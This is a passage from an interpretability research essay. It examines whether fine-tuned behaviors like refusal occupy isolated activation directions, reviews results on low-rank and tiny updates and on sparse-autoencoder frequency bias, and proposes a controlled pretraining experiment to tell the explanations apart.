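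The earlier calculations showed that a direction can control a behavior without being isolated. It can also do so while accounting for little of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in which one component held only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector. Swapping that component for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so on 5%. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the highest-variance direction at one site had no functional effect after the first token. A search for high-variance directions can therefore miss important ones and turn up some that have no effect.

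### Other reasons a behavior may look like one direction

Five other explanations could account for the visible directions, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of older directions | The direction exists and has effects before post-training | Good for character traits, mixed for refusal, weaker for giving in |
| Small updates | A low-rank change, or one with little information, is enough to install the behavior | Good for insecure code and some reasoning tasks |
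| Uniform training data | More varied examples spread the behavior over more directions or weaken its trace | Supported for refusal in one small model and for false facts |
| Methods that return one vector | Methods that can return several vectors find more of them | Supported for refusal |
| Choice of behaviors that researchers can name | A random sample of learned behaviors contains fewer clean directions | Not tested |

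A fine-tuned behavior can reuse a direction from pretraining and still be isolated from other features, because pretraining may have already isolated that direction. But if the behavior reuses a typical pretraining direction, the simplest expectation is that it overlaps with other features about as much as they overlap with one another.

Methods other than difference in means can also influence the results. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, for instance to find latents that only the fine-tuned model uses. A study by Lindsey and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A follow-up reproduced this gap in a toy model with 700 known factors and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, but the gap disappeared with 450 factors and 4,096 latents.

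The dictionary's training objective was part of the cause. In a small dictionary, a shared latent reduces the error for both models, so a latent exclusive to one model must be active more often to be worth including. Such a search can make newly learned features look more frequent than they are, so it could seem to support the argument for resistance even if the models stored new and old features in the same way.

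Researchers' choice of behaviors is the hardest influence to assess. Refusal is easy to count and has an obvious opposite. A model may also have learned when to add an example, or how much background to give before answering, but nobody has a standard test for these habits. Researchers could estimate how often learned behaviors have clean directions by collecting differences between a base model's answers and a chat model's, then sampling some at random. They would need to look for a direction that controls each one and report the failures as well as the successes.

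### How small an update can install a behavior

The size of a weight update can mean the number of trainable parameters, the rank of the change to each weight matrix, or the number of activation directions the change affects. These three measures can differ greatly.

The first of these has a standard measure called intrinsic dimension. Training keeps the original weights θ₀ and adds a fixed random matrix P multiplied by a short list z of trainable numbers:

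θ = θ₀ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest list that reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, usually 90%. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that only 200 numbers were needed to reach 90% for RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. That threshold is somewhat easier to reach than it sounds, because about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases and always answering yes already scores well.

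Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that this dimension tends to be lower for larger models. This suggests that a model that has already learned a great deal may need only a small change to acquire a new behavior late in training, whether or not the behavior's direction overlaps with others.

Experiments on rank lead to similar conclusions. *LoRA* (2021), the original paper on low-rank adaptation, found that rank 1 was enough on two tasks when training changed both attention's query and value matrices. The strongest directions from a rank-8 run also appeared in a rank-64 run, and the rest may have been mostly noise. *LoRA* warns that a small rank might not be enough if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data.

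A more restricted test in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* used a single rank-1 change in one MLP matrix, so training could write only one new vector to the residual stream. The paper compares it with a rank-32 change to all matrices in all layers:

| Task | One rank-1 change | Rank 32 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Risky economic choices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 |
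| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 |

These are scores on held-out tests, and the paper reports each rank-1 result at its best layer. For insecure code, one vector of varying strength was enough. The word game requires longer and more varied conversations, and rank 1 did less well on it. A behavior can therefore be simple to install even if full fine-tuning would install it in a more complicated way.

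Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest input and output directions of the original matrix, so the update mostly recombines directions that the model already uses strongly. The small matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v, which several weight matrices can share.

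They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K math problems, using either reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers or supervised fine-tuning on written solutions.

| Numbers trained | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 15-point gain from training 13 numbers depends on which starting score is used. Elsewhere the paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure from other researchers, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points. But in that comparison the average over six math benchmarks rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full training, so the small update achieves about two thirds of the gain from full training.

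Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the training methods to the information each provides. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and features that don't affect the reward tend to average out over many attempts. A written solution also teaches its wording and format, and nothing in the training signal separates these from the parts that matter. If this explanation extends to other behaviors, behaviors learned through reinforcement learning should need smaller updates than those learned through imitation. Preference training also provides very little information per example, which may be one of several reasons ablation removed more refusal from OLMo after preference training than before it.

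For such a small update to work, the model must already have most of the ability. Llama models needed more trained values than Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result therefore supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing abilities, as well as the idea that small updates can be enough.

A small update can still affect more than one activation direction. If TinyLoRA used one number shared across Llama 3 70B, that number would change 560 matrices, seven in each of 80 layers. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-1 training on 1,000 worked examples recovered most of the reasoning gain of full fine-tuning in a model with 32 billion parameters. But that training changed seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers. Two of the seven write to the residual stream, so the training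 could add as many as 128 different vectors to it.

Even if fine-tuning adds exactly one vector, that vector may overlap with thousands of others, so it isn't necessarily isolated. How easily a behavior can be removed doesn't settle the question either. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites studies by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues in which post-training had more difficulty removing behaviors learned in pretraining than in the reverse case. But a small late change would be easy to undo whether or not its direction was isolated.

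### Facts, frequency and sparse dictionaries

The contrast with pretraining knowledge assumes that models store facts in superposition, and the evidence for this is also indirect. Shi and colleagues found no case of anyone counting the recoverable features in a layer of a trained network and comparing the count with the layer's number of dimensions. One supporting result is that the loss of open language models is inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91, close to the exponent of 1 that a toy model with strong superposition predicts. But that analysis treats tokens as features and examines only the last step of the model, where activations become token probabilities.

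Sparse dictionaries often contain clear latents for common dispositions and lack latents for many facts, but this is not a direct comparison of the two, because dictionaries find frequent features more easily. Templeton and colleagues needed larger dictionaries for rarer concepts, and enlarging a dictionary brought diminishing returns. Their largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as their smallest, but only about 11 times as many that ever activated on the test text.

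How often a feature appears in the training text also matters. Shi and colleagues mention a common setup that uses 500 million tokens per dictionary. If a caution feature is active on 1 token in 1,000 and a feature for a fact about a small town on 1 in 10 million, the first appears 500,000 times in training and the second 50 times. The dictionary could learn the first and miss the second even if both overlapped equally with other features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) similarly warns that SAEs can learn what is common in pretraining data and miss rare concepts in a specialized field.

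Tests with known features support this. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that in synthetic data, SAEs recovered frequently active features better than rare ones. Under one set of assumptions, an SAE that explained 67% of the variance recovered only 3 of 3,200 known directions, while under another it recovered almost all of them.

The training method also affects how well an SAE recovers rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) stored 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and divided them into five groups by frequency. Methods for reviving inactive latents improved recovery even among rare features, and another method, BeFOND, recovered more features in every group. All the methods were tested on the same task, so a difference in what SAEs find may come from how they were trained rather than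 from how a model stores the features.

Rarity can help an SAE recover features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover all the true features if its dictionary is large enough and the features are so sparse that almost no two are active together. The proof assumes that features interfere in a particular way, and it does not account for limited training text. For real dictionaries, the main problem is that some features are much rarer than others.

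A feature missing from an SAE's dictionary may still be easy to read from the model's activations. In a study of chess-playing models by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage of known board properties, while probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Facts that have no SAE latent may also have clear directions that nobody has looked for with labeled examples.

Ordinary concepts have received such labeled comparisons, though with different tests from those used for refusal. Wu and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 toward 500 concepts and scored the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and containing the concept. Difference-in-means directions averaged 0.24, and prompting averaged 0.89. This test is harder than making a model refuse, because the answer must include the concept and still follow the instruction, while a refusal abandons the instruction.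 A fair comparison with the apparently much stronger control that one direction has over refusal would apply the same test to concepts and dispositions.

No published experiment appears to have taught a model facts and dispositions at equal frequency and compared how much their directions overlap with other features. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning come closest, but they measured how readable the traces of facts and behaviors were, not overlap.

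### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate the explanations by teaching the same behavior to copies of a small model at different points in training and with different frequencies. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2,048-dimensional activations would be large enough to have many ordinary features and small enough to pretrain repeatedly.

Some copies of the model would learn one new disposition, such as answering cautiously whenever an invented word appears in the prompt. Others would learn an invented fact, such as the color of an animal with an invented name. A third group would learn a style rule, chosen arbitrarily so that the model is less likely to reuse an older direction. The timing would also vary, with some copies trained on the examples early in pretraining, some near the end of it, and some in post-training.

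The invented word or name would appear in 50%, 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% of the documents during the teaching period. The number of examples should be the same at every frequency, since otherwise the more frequent behaviors would also be learned better. With 2,000 examples, the period would last 4,000 documents at the highest frequency and 4 million at the lowest. Training would update all the weights in every copy, with the same loss and varied wording, so that neither LoRA nor a stock phrase could impose a single direction.

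All copies should then train on the same ordinary text, with a small fixed share of reminders, before anyone compares them. Otherwise, the late behavior would also be the most recent. This further training can also reveal differences between models that behaved alike before it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of models trained on web text, then on music data, then on instructions. The models in each pair differed only in whether the first stage included some of the music data. They performed similarly on music after the second stage but often differed substantially after the third.

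To measure rank, researchers would record how the activations shift on prompts with the trigger and compute the stable rank of the shifts. They would also count how many directions they must ablate to suppress the behavior. To measure overlap, they would list perhaps 1,000 ordinary features, such as languages, topics and tones, and estimate each feature's direction from labeled examples. They would then sum the squared cosines between the new behavior's direction and each feature's direction. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the sum would be about 0.49. Real features' directions are not random, so a better baseline is the same sum for pretraining features of similar frequency.

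A poorly estimated direction can look more isolated from other features than it is. If an estimate has a cosine of only 0.62 with the true direction, a real overlap of 0.2 with another feature shrinks to about 0.12 on average, and its square falls from 0.04 to 0.015. Researchers should therefore estimate every direction, including those for rare triggers, from the same large number of examples. They should also steer along the new direction and measure how much the other features' readings change, because the directions a model writes along can differ from those it reads along.

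| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Late copies have less overlap at every frequency, for facts and dispositions alike | Late learning itself |
| Overlap falls as frequency rises, whenever the model learned the behavior | Frequency |
| Dispositions overlap less than facts at the same time and frequency | A special way of storing dispositions |
| Late changes have a lower rank but the same overlap | Small updates |
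| The direction matches one that existed before the behavior | Reuse |

More than one of these results could occur together, so the experiment would need several random seeds for each combination. A toy version would need much less compute. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) provides a way to follow known features through continual learning, in which a network learns from changing data. It presents the network with one pure feature at a time and records the direction that represents the feature at different points in training. Researchers could introduce a frequent new feature halfway through training and compare its overlaps with those of the same feature in a network that had it from the start.
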